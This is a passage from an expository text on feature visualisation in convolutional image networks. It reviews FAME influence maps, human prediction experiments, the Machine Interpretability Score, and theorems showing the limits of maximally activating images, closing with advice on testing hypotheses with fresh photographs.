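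A unit's position need not match the position of what activates it. A three-pixel filter with weights 1, 0 and 0 copies the pixel to the left of its centre. Two such layers copy the pixel two places to the left, so the unit above pixel 5 depends only on pixel 3. After ten layers the shift is ten pixels. Trained filters are less extreme, but training does not require the pixels that influence a unit to be centred beneath it.

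FAME measures the influence on each position directly:

1. Take a photograph and choose one position in the grid.
2. Add up the sizes of all the activations there, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute value and subtract 1/255 of the result from the image. The most influential pixel value changes by one level of an ordinary image file.
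4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times, to bring the activations towards zero.
5. Map how much each pixel has changed, and blur the map slightly.

On a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a shallow face-recognition network, each position depended mostly on the area beneath it. In two deeper face-recognition networks, positions along the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that heatmaps stretched over the image can mislead. A few photographs can show that the assumption that each position depends mostly on the area beneath it sometimes fails, but they can't establish how often.

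For whole classes, FAME was compared with other heatmaps on 5,000 photographs. The overlap score measures how well the highlighted region matches the box around the object, at a threshold of 0.3. The removal scores are higher when removing the most important pixels causes a larger drop in the network's performance.

| Method | Overlap with object | Removing 10% of pixels | Removing 50% of pixels |
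|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 0.27 | 2.26 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 0.43 | 2.17 |

FAME was clearly the best at finding the few pixels that matter most, but it had no advantage once half the pixels were missing. The overlap scores are harder to interpret, because a network may use only part of an object. FAME is also slow, since every map needs many steps.

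To study one channel, one can replace the sum in step 2 with that channel's activation. The resulting map shows where a change would lower the activation, which is not always where the pattern is. For the filter −1, 1, −1, for example, the map can mark the dark neighbours as strongly as the bright centre. A highlighted background may contain nothing that the channel detects. To test whether the highlighted region causes the activation, one can edit that region and, separately, an equally large region elsewhere, then compare how much the activation changes.

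### Matching the test to the mistake

| Wrong reading | Test | Result that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A correlated background or object, such as a clock, taken for the cause | Edit the pattern and its surroundings separately | The activation follows the surroundings, or the pattern works without them |
| A texture taken for an object, such as fur for a dog's head | Search for varied images, or keep the texture and remove the object's shape | The activation stays high without the object |
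| One of several patterns taken for the only one | Label photographs from the whole range, and search for strong activation without the pattern | A second kind of image activates the channel |
| The patch beneath a unit taken for the cause | Map the influential pixels with FAME, then edit outside the patch | The activation changes although the patch does not |

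## How well people predict activations from the images

Testing a single channel as thoroughly as the curve detectors were tested takes an expert many hours. Most people who use feature visualisations look at them and form an impression of what the channel detects. A correct impression should help them predict how the channel responds to new photographs, and several experiments have measured how often it does. The largest experiments used dataset examples and pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, so their results may not hold for later methods such as MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS.

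### The prediction task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a task that later studies adapted:

1. Choose a channel and collect reference images for it, usually nine with a very high average activation and nine with a very low one.
2. Show the two sets on opposite sides of a screen.
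3. Between them, show two new photographs, called queries. One activates the channel strongly and the other suppresses it.
4. Ask the participant which query activates the channel more, and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 3.

The chance level is the accuracy that pure guessing would give, which is 50% with two options. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

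A = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2A − 1

A participant with 80% accuracy then knows the answer 60% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy knows it only 20% of the time. Real participants are often partly sure, so k is only a rough estimate.

### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments on InceptionV1. In the first, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels with synthetic references, photographs as references, and no references. The second used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of them unfamiliar with these networks, and also varied the number of references. The margins are two standard errors.

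| Experiment | References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | One high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without references, accuracy was close to chance, so the synthetic images clearly helped. But photographs helped more in every comparison. In the first experiment, people made errors in 18% of trials with synthetic images and 8% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they were much more often very confident in them. The score for synthetic images dropped ten points between the experiments, which used different people and channels, and this shows how much it depends on such choices.

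One possible reason for the difference is that the synthetic images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful pattern. Another possible reason is that, as *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports, a network processes synthetic images largely along different paths from photographs.

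A more serious objection is that the photographs have an unfair advantage because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images often consider it a strength that these images don't have to look natural, because this should let them show more precisely what a channel detects.

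The reply justifies testing on photographs, but people can still answer correctly with the wrong explanation. Suppose a channel detects wheels and all nine strong references show cars on roads. If the queries are a car on a road and a bowl of soup, someone who thinks the channel detects roads will choose correctly. The task therefore measures how well people predict activations on typical photographs, which is useful, but not whether they have found what causes the activations.

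### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understood what causes a channel to activate. They made both queries from one photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel, covering part of it with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image. One query had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the query with the higher activation. For example, if the channel detects wheels, they should choose the query with visible wheels, which they couldn't work out from a description as vague as "cars on roads".

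The experiment covered 18 channels. Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, with nine references in every condition that had any:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

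P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the synthetic images improve accuracy by about 7 percentage points here, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. A baseline without reference images is important because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. For example, covering a dog usually changes an activation more than covering the sky.

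Simple rules did nearly as well as the visualisations. Always choosing the query whose main object was less covered was 63% accurate, averaged over three researchers who judged what the main object was. A majority vote among the three would have raised this to 70%. Pooling three judgements gives the rule an advantage over individual participants, but the rule uses no information about the channel. Choosing the query whose covered area had less contrast was also 63% accurate.

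Photographs no longer showed the large advantage they had in the earlier task. This is consistent with the suspicion that part of that advantage came from a general resemblance between references and queries, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to prove it. Given the margins of error, synthetic images and photographs could still differ by about five points in either direction.

People did no better with the blurred photographs, which marked the patch that mattered most, than with ordinary photographs. Either they could not tell what the patches had in common, or knowing it was not enough to compare the two squares. If knowing it was not enough, the task would be too insensitive to distinguish good explanations from mediocre ones. A large square may cover only part of the relevant pattern, or irrelevant things as well, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and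 shape limit precision. Still, accuracy tended to rise when the two queries differed more in activation.

Covering part of a photograph could also make the network behave unnaturally. To check, the researchers compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering, and found an overlap for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the squares did not disrupt the network as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any single channel, which could still respond to the edges of a square.

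### Experts and ordinary participants

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and others in their second experiment, and both groups did better with photographs. This gives some support for recruiting people online instead of researchers who work with these networks, but with ten experts and 13 other people, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The 2021 study also repeated the original comparison online, with some of the same channels, and people again did better with photographs.

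In the task with covered photographs, the two researchers who had designed the experiment were only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, even though they had labelled the queries beforehand and saw the same images in several conditions, which may have helped them. The online participants' low accuracy therefore can't be due mainly to carelessness or misunderstanding the task.

These comparisons test only what experts can learn by looking at the images, though many published galleries offer little besides images. A researcher can also inspect the weights, or edit a photograph and measure the effect, as in the work on curve detectors.

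### What the averages hide

An average accuracy of 67% could mean that people do slightly better than chance on every channel, or that they always answer correctly for 34% of the channels and guess for the rest. In the second case, the visualisations would be excellent for a minority of channels, provided one could tell which channels those were.

In the 2021 results, accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most channels and high for a few. One easy channel seemed to detect a combination of yellow and black that was obvious in both the reference and query images. People did clearly worse than chance on one channel, which means the images misled them.

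They also disagreed about individual trials. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa reached at most 0.40 in the 2021 study. For two people who choose each side half the time, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. People who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another, so one person's description of a feature visualisation is weak evidence of what others would see in it.

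Borowski and colleagues included nine channels in their first experiment that were selected because they looked easy to interpret. People were only slightly more accurate on these than on random channels. Some channels were difficult with one kind of reference image but not the other. For one channel, four of ten people answered correctly with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs, while another channel showed the reverse. Four out of ten is well within the range of guessing, and ten answers per channel are too few to rank the channels reliably.

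### Less extreme photographs

All the results so far come from photographs near the ends of the activation range. In the first experiment, the strongly activating query always came from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose such extremes to measure the best performance people could achieve with the images, and warned that less extreme queries might give a different result.

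In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested less extreme queries on two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same extreme references but took the queries from the 99th percentile of activations. In a collection of 1.2 million photographs, only about 12,000 activate a channel more strongly than a photograph at that percentile. Even so, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images as references. It also fell sharply with photographs as references, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Channels that were easy to predict with extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with less extreme ones.

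This could be unfair if weaker activations have a different cause, because the references would then show the wrong pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes a sharp change in behaviour less likely but does not rule out several causes. For example, two equally common normal distributions with the same spread merge into a single peak if their means are no more than two standard deviations apart. A channel that responds to cats and, somewhat less, to cars could easily produce such a distribution.

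People who had seen only the extremes could hardly predict the activations in between. This matters because weaker activations can make up most of a channel's output, as they do for curve detector 379. Reference images sampled at several activation levels might help, but these experiments did not include any.

### Larger and newer networks

The same 2023 study compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more channels and less need for superposition. Training on more images might also make a network rely on the same features as people do. For each network, the researchers chose 84 channels (or single neurons, in vision transformers) at random and collected answers from 30 people on each one.

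People were about 80% accurate for all nine networks when both the references and the queries were extreme photographs. Neither network size nor training data made a clear difference. People did no better on two networks trained on 400 million images than on counterparts trained on about one million. Accuracy was lower for the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than for GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

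Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both. With synthetic images, participants scored significantly higher on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, as expected from its clearer images. They were predicting the adversarially trained network's own activations, so the improvement is real for that network, but photographs still helped much more.

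The comparison of networks is more convincing for photographs than for synthetic images. Researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues later reported that it works poorly on many newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network but could not revisit every setting. Some of the low scores for synthetic images may therefore be due to a method that did not suit the network.

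Another objection is that single channels are the wrong thing to study if networks represent features as combinations of channels. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment assumes one feature per channel. They reply that the approach cannot be entirely misguided because people do better than chance, and that this result doesn't rule out other ways of representing features.

### Replacing the participants with a program

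Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels in this way would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore developed the Machine Interpretability Score, in which a program does the task (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024). The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

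Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of references E. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the corresponding queries. For each query, the program computes how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

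where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and α sets how quickly p approaches 1. The score for a channel is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

The paper gives α as 0.16, but this cannot be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so p could never exceed 0.65, while the published scores reach 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. For example, if the strong query has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, Δ(q⁺) is 0.2. If the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4, Δ(q⁻) is −0.05. Dividing the difference of 0.25 by 0.16 gives 1.56, so p is 0.83.

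The score agrees closely with the human results from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for individual channels. For individual channels, the highest correlation one could expect is about 0.82, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers. If the true accuracy for a channel is 80%, the standard error with 30 answers is about 7 percentage points.

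Zimmermann and colleagues also used the scores to predict in advance which channels people would find easy or difficult. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 channels with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out those that people had already judged. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 new participants, who did best on the high group and worst on the low one, with random channels in between. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation, because the program identified easy and difficult channels before anyone had been tested on them.

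The program made it possible to compare 835 networks, with more than 70 million channels and neurons in total. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A ResNet-50's score peaked after the first pass through the training data, then fell as its accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

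These comparisons used photographs as references, and most used extreme queries, so they provide little evidence about how readable the networks' synthetic images are. The score also has the same main weakness as the original task, because the program can match cars on roads without isolating the wheels. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary channels and sparse autoencoder features did not differ systematically.

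### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer visualisation methods may help people predict activations better than the one in these experiments did. In Görgün and colleagues' study, people chose correctly somewhat more often with VITAL than with the Fourier method. The ratings of EnergyDPS covered only clarity, not prediction.

Automatic measures have also become more detailed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes four, all computed from representations of the meaning of a channel's example images. Clarity measures how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, polysemanticity measures whether they contain several distinct meanings, similarity compares two concepts, and redundancy measures how much a set of concepts overlaps. User studies compared the first three measures with human perception. A high clarity score can help someone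 choose which channels to examine, but examples with an obvious theme may still give a wrong idea of what activates the channel.

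## What a maximally activating image cannot establish

Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One channel has an activation of x⁹ and another has an activation of 1 − (1 − x)⁹. A white pixel gives both channels their highest activation, 1, and a black pixel gives both their lowest, 0. A search for the extremes therefore returns the same two images and the same two numbers for both channels. Between the extremes, they behave very differently:

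| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁹ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.387 |
| 1 − (1 − x)⁹ | 0.613 | 0.925 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The channel x⁹ responds strongly only to a pixel that is almost white, while 1 − (1 − x)⁹ responds strongly to any pixel that is not fairly dark. Both respond least to black and most to white, so someone who has seen only those two extreme images cannot tell which channel produced them, and so cannot predict the response to a grey pixel. Geirhos and colleagues proved in 2024 that nearly every kind of function has this problem, including the functions that neural networks compute.

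### What the reader of a visualisation has to predict

Their theorems assume that the reader of a visualisation knows four things: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the activation of each. The reader may also know what kind of function the channel computes, for example that it never falls as pixels get brighter, but does not know the weights or the activation of any other image. In practice, readers often know less, because a search may stop at a lower peak and many published galleries show neither the lowest image nor any numbers.

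The reader then has to predict the activation f(x) for every possible image x. Geirhos and colleagues consider three versions of this task:

- predict the exact activation
- predict it to within a fixed margin
- say only whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest activation

A person or a program may use any rule to make a prediction from the visualisation. The theorems measure the rule by its largest error on any image.

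Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, without using either picture, gives an error of at most half the range. By the theorems' definition, the pictures are useful only if a rule that uses them has a lower maximum error.

### Why the pictures do not improve the guarantee

Any rule receives the same information about x⁹ and 1 − (1 − x)⁹, so it must make the same prediction g for both. At x = 0.5 the two activations are 0.996 apart, which means that

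|g − 0.002| + |g − 0.998| ≥ 0.996

At least one of the two errors is therefore 0.498 or more. With an exponent of 20 instead of 9, this bound is 0.499999, so looking at the pictures is barely better than always guessing 0.5.

The published proof uses two functions made of straight pieces, defined along the line from any lowest-activation image to any highest-activation image. One function stays at its minimum until the halfway point and then climbs steadily to the maximum, while the other climbs steadily to the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. The functions differ by the full range at that point, so any rule that predicts the activation there from the two images alone is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Any such rule is also wrong for one of them if it predicts only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

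Each of these functions reaches an extreme at many points, so the proof works only if the search returns the same points for both. A proof using the powers of x doesn't need this condition, because each power has only one highest and one lowest point.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any rule, and for nearly any visualisation a channel could have, the rule fails for some function with exactly that visualisation. A rule can still be right about a particular channel. For example, a rule that always answers x⁹ is perfect for the channel x⁹.

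### Which assumptions help

Knowing more about the function could in principle rule out the troublesome pairs. The table shows how far each assumption helps.

| What the reader knows about the function | Error that no rule can avoid, as a share of the range | Can the reader tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | half | no |
| It is a neural network | half | no |
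| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | half | no |
| It never falls as pixels get brighter | half | no |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | half, unless L is small | only if L is small |
| It is convex | at least a quarter | no |
| It is affine, with several pixels | up to half | no |
| It is affine, with one pixel | none | yes |
| It is constant | none | yes |

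A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and a large enough one can reproduce either function from the proof exactly. Training does not remove the ambiguity in principle. For any function f with values between 0 and 1, we can construct training data by drawing random images and giving each image x the label 1 with probability f(x) and the label 0 otherwise. The best possible prediction of the label is then f(x), so perfect training produces f. But this argument relies on choosing the training data to suit f, so it does not show that a network trained on labelled photographs would learn such a function.

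A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two images. Geirhos and colleagues measure this distance as the largest change in any one pixel. In the one-pixel example, f(x) = x is the only possible function when L = 1, so the reader can predict the activation for every image. With L = 1.2, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With L = 2, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Both functions in the opening example have L = 9.

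Even a small L barely constrains the activations of full-sized images. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, L must be at least 1, and an image at distance d from the image with the lowest activation can have an activation of up to L × d. If even one pixel is white in one image and black in the other, d is at least 1, so the limit is also at least 1 and rules out no activation. The same happens when measuring from the image with the highest activation. The assumption therefore helps mainly with images that are close to one of these two images in every pixel.

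**Convex functions.** The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. This is true of x⁹ but not of 1 − (1 − x)⁹, so knowing that the channel is convex would settle the opening example. Other pairs of convex functions still share the same extremes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that an error of a quarter of the range is unavoidable, but the unavoidable error can be close to half. For example, x and x¹⁰⁰ are both convex and have the same extremes, yet at x = 0.9 their values are 0.9 and 0.00003. Any single prediction at that point is wrong by at least 0.449 for one of them.

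**Affine functions.** An affine function is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. With one pixel its graph is a straight line, and the two extremes determine it completely:

f(x) = f_min + (f_max − f_min) · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

With two pixels this no longer works. Compare

0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Two linear units that read the same two pixels can both have their maximum activation of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. Yet when both pixels are white, one unit's activation can be 0.9 and the other's 0.1. Optimisation turns every pixel with a positive weight fully white, however small the weight, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

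This result depends on how the search limits the image. If it fixes the image's overall magnitude instead of the range of each pixel, the best image is proportional to the weights, as in the first section, and so shows their relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could also make an affine function predictable. A regulariser can therefore add information to an image as well as improve its appearance, although a deep network has no single set of pixel weights to recover.

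### Worst cases and trained networks

These are worst-case guarantees, and a trained network may be far more regular than the worst case. If 99 of every 100 trained channels with a certain visualisation behaved like x⁹, guessing x⁹ would nearly always be right, and the theorem would still be true.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily learn, and that each one extends to a large family. But they accept that some of these functions may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. Finding out how likely each one is would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which is a large open problem in learning theory.

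The theorems measure error on the worst image in pixel space, where almost every image is static, and most people would not mind a prediction that fails only on static. The opening example is more troubling because its two functions differ almost everywhere. Over all brightness levels, x⁹ averages 0.1 and 1 − (1 − x)⁹ averages 0.9, so any rule has an average error of at least 0.4 on at least one of them. However, this average weights every brightness equally, while photographs are spread very unevenly through pixel space.

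The human experiments provide average-case evidence, since people who saw synthetic images predicted the activations of extreme photographs better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit the channels tested and would then fail on other functions with the same visualisations. As far as they know, nobody can yet tell in advance which case applies. This is logically correct, but the failures don't matter in practice if training never produces those other functions.

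The theory also suggests that people should find simpler units easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which earlier experiments had measured human accuracy. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs, ran 512 steps and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is always zero for a linear function.

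Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people, with a rank correlation of −0.36, or about 13% of the variation in the ranks. Including all the later steps weakened the relationship. How far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images had a correlation of only 0.02 with human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, and the −0.36 correlation could easily be partly due to chance, since it depends on how many steps one counts.

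### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

The theorems do not establish whether the visualisations of an ordinary trained network are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues investigated this by comparing how InceptionV1 processes visualisations and photographs. If the visualisation for the class "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, in the earlier layers as well as at the output.

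They chose class units in the final layer because it is clear what these units should respond to. For each layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. This measure ranks the activations within each image and compares the ranks, so the result doesn't change if one image activates the whole layer more strongly.

Here is a made-up layer with four units, in which each image is compared with one photograph of a cat:

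| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 9, 6, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | – |
| Another cat photograph | 5, 8, 2, 0 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 2, 4, 7, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.2 |
| "Cat" visualisation | 90, 10, 40, 20 | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 0.4 |

The raw correlations are hard to compare across layers, because some layers respond similarly to almost any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale them:

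scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. In the made-up layer, the score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.33.

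Geirhos and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, and only photographs that the network classified correctly. They used a sample because comparing all classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In those early and middle layers, a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The later rise is less surprising, because the search maximises a class score that the network computes from its last layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

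Visualisations might score badly only because they are unusual images. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the scale with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but ordinary networks are about 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled one another more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

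Unfamiliar objects alone therefore can't explain the low scores. But both collections are photographs, with ordinary colours, lighting and texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations may be much further from the training images than NINCO is. Paintings or line drawings of the same classes would make a stricter comparison.

### How much the low similarity proves

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result is a serious warning about the method they tested, but their measurements do not fully support this conclusion.

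One difficulty is that the correlation treats each position in a layer separately. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, which matches 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. Photographs often show one cat near the middle, while a visualisation may have eyes and fur all over the canvas. The visualisation could therefore activate the same channels as the photographs but get a low score because it activates them in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

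The scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.22 in some layer and photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.20, an error of 0.005 in the visualisation's correlation changes its score by 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. Even so, a score near 0 is weak evidence in any layer that barely distinguishes the classes.

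How much the low similarity between activations for optimised images and photographs matters depends on what the visualisation is supposed to explain. Suppose the picture for a class shows dog faces in strange colours. Someone may conclude that dog faces raise the class score, and photographs may confirm this, even though the colours change the activations in many layers. The low similarity is stronger evidence against claims about the steps by which the network recognises a dog. It also casts doubt on the conclusion about dog faces, because units in the middle layers that detect parts of dogs should respond to both kinds of image.

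The published comparison covers one method, from 2017, applied to class units in one network. It does not directly test visualisations of channels inside the network, which people most often use to work out what a channel detects.

A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check easily, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. The strong image priors described earlier could produce this kind of picture.

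### Similar comparisons for later methods

Studies of some later methods include similar comparisons. In the layer-by-layer test of feature accentuation, for example, the method had an advantage because it started from a photograph.

Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of five dog breeds with photographs, using activations from the layer of ResNet50 just before the class scores. They plotted the images on a two-dimensional map that places those with similar activations close together. The Fourier method's images gathered at a single point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's lay near the centres of the correct breeds' groups. DeepInversion's images also fell into the correct groups, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them, so activations like those of photographs do not guarantee a recognisable picture.

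For photographs of a Maltese dog, ResNet50 gave the correct breed a probability of 0.98, and its second guess was the Lhasa, another small dog. For MACO's picture of the Maltese class, its first guess was a silky terrier (0.41) and its second was a coral reef (0.20). The coral reef guess suggests that the picture contains patterns that photographs of the breed do not. For VITAL's picture, the guesses were almost the same as for photographs.

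VITAL matches the activations of photographs, so its good results here partly follow from its design. The map also covers only a late layer, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found low similarity in the earlier layers. Running VITAL through their full check would be informative, particularly because the check takes into account the positions of activations, which VITAL does not use.

Optimised images may also mislead when the network is a model of something else. Bladon and Bent warn that their images for brain regions go beyond anything found in natural images. The model may respond to such an image because of a quirk in how it predicts brain responses, in which case the image is not evidence about the brain.

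### Exploration and confirmation

*Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, says that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommends combining it with other tools. The paper appeared seven years before the theorems, so it is not a reply to them, but its recommendation works as a defence. The theorems apply to a reader who has only the images with extreme activations, but a researcher with access to the network can measure the activation of any image and inspect the weights.

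The other evidence helps less when it comes from near the maximum. In the opening example, one measurement at x = 0.5 is enough to tell x⁹ from 1 − (1 − x)⁹. A measurement at x = 0.99 is much less useful because the values are 0.91 and 1.00, and a little noise could hide the difference. Adding the photographs with the highest activation to a visualisation is often like measuring at 0.99. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their argument extends to the five or ten most activating images, since two simple functions can have the same top images and still behave differently on nearby ones.

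*Feature Visualization* also claims that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from mere correlations. The defence is weaker for this claim, because a reader who accepts it may treat the image as proof of a cause and see no need for another test.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a channel might detect, but not as evidence to confirm it. The work on curve detectors used the images to form a hypothesis and tested it with drawn curves, labelled photographs and weights. An image can still count against a claim, as the pictures without eyes did for the supposed dog-head detector in InceptionV1.

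Using a maximally activating image to confirm what a network detects is especially risky when the network comes from someone else, because its owner can change its visualisations completely with little effect on its accuracy.

Researchers need different images for forming an idea about a channel and for testing it. Suppose a visualisation suggests that a channel detects dog fur. Before measuring anything else, the researcher can write down that a furry rug should activate the channel strongly and a short-haired dog should not, and define what counts as strong. The researcher can then measure the channel's response to photographs of both that played no part in forming the idea. If the rug doesn't activate the channel strongly and the researcher decides that the channel needs fur next to an eye, testing this new idea requires new photographs, because the old ones helped to suggest it.
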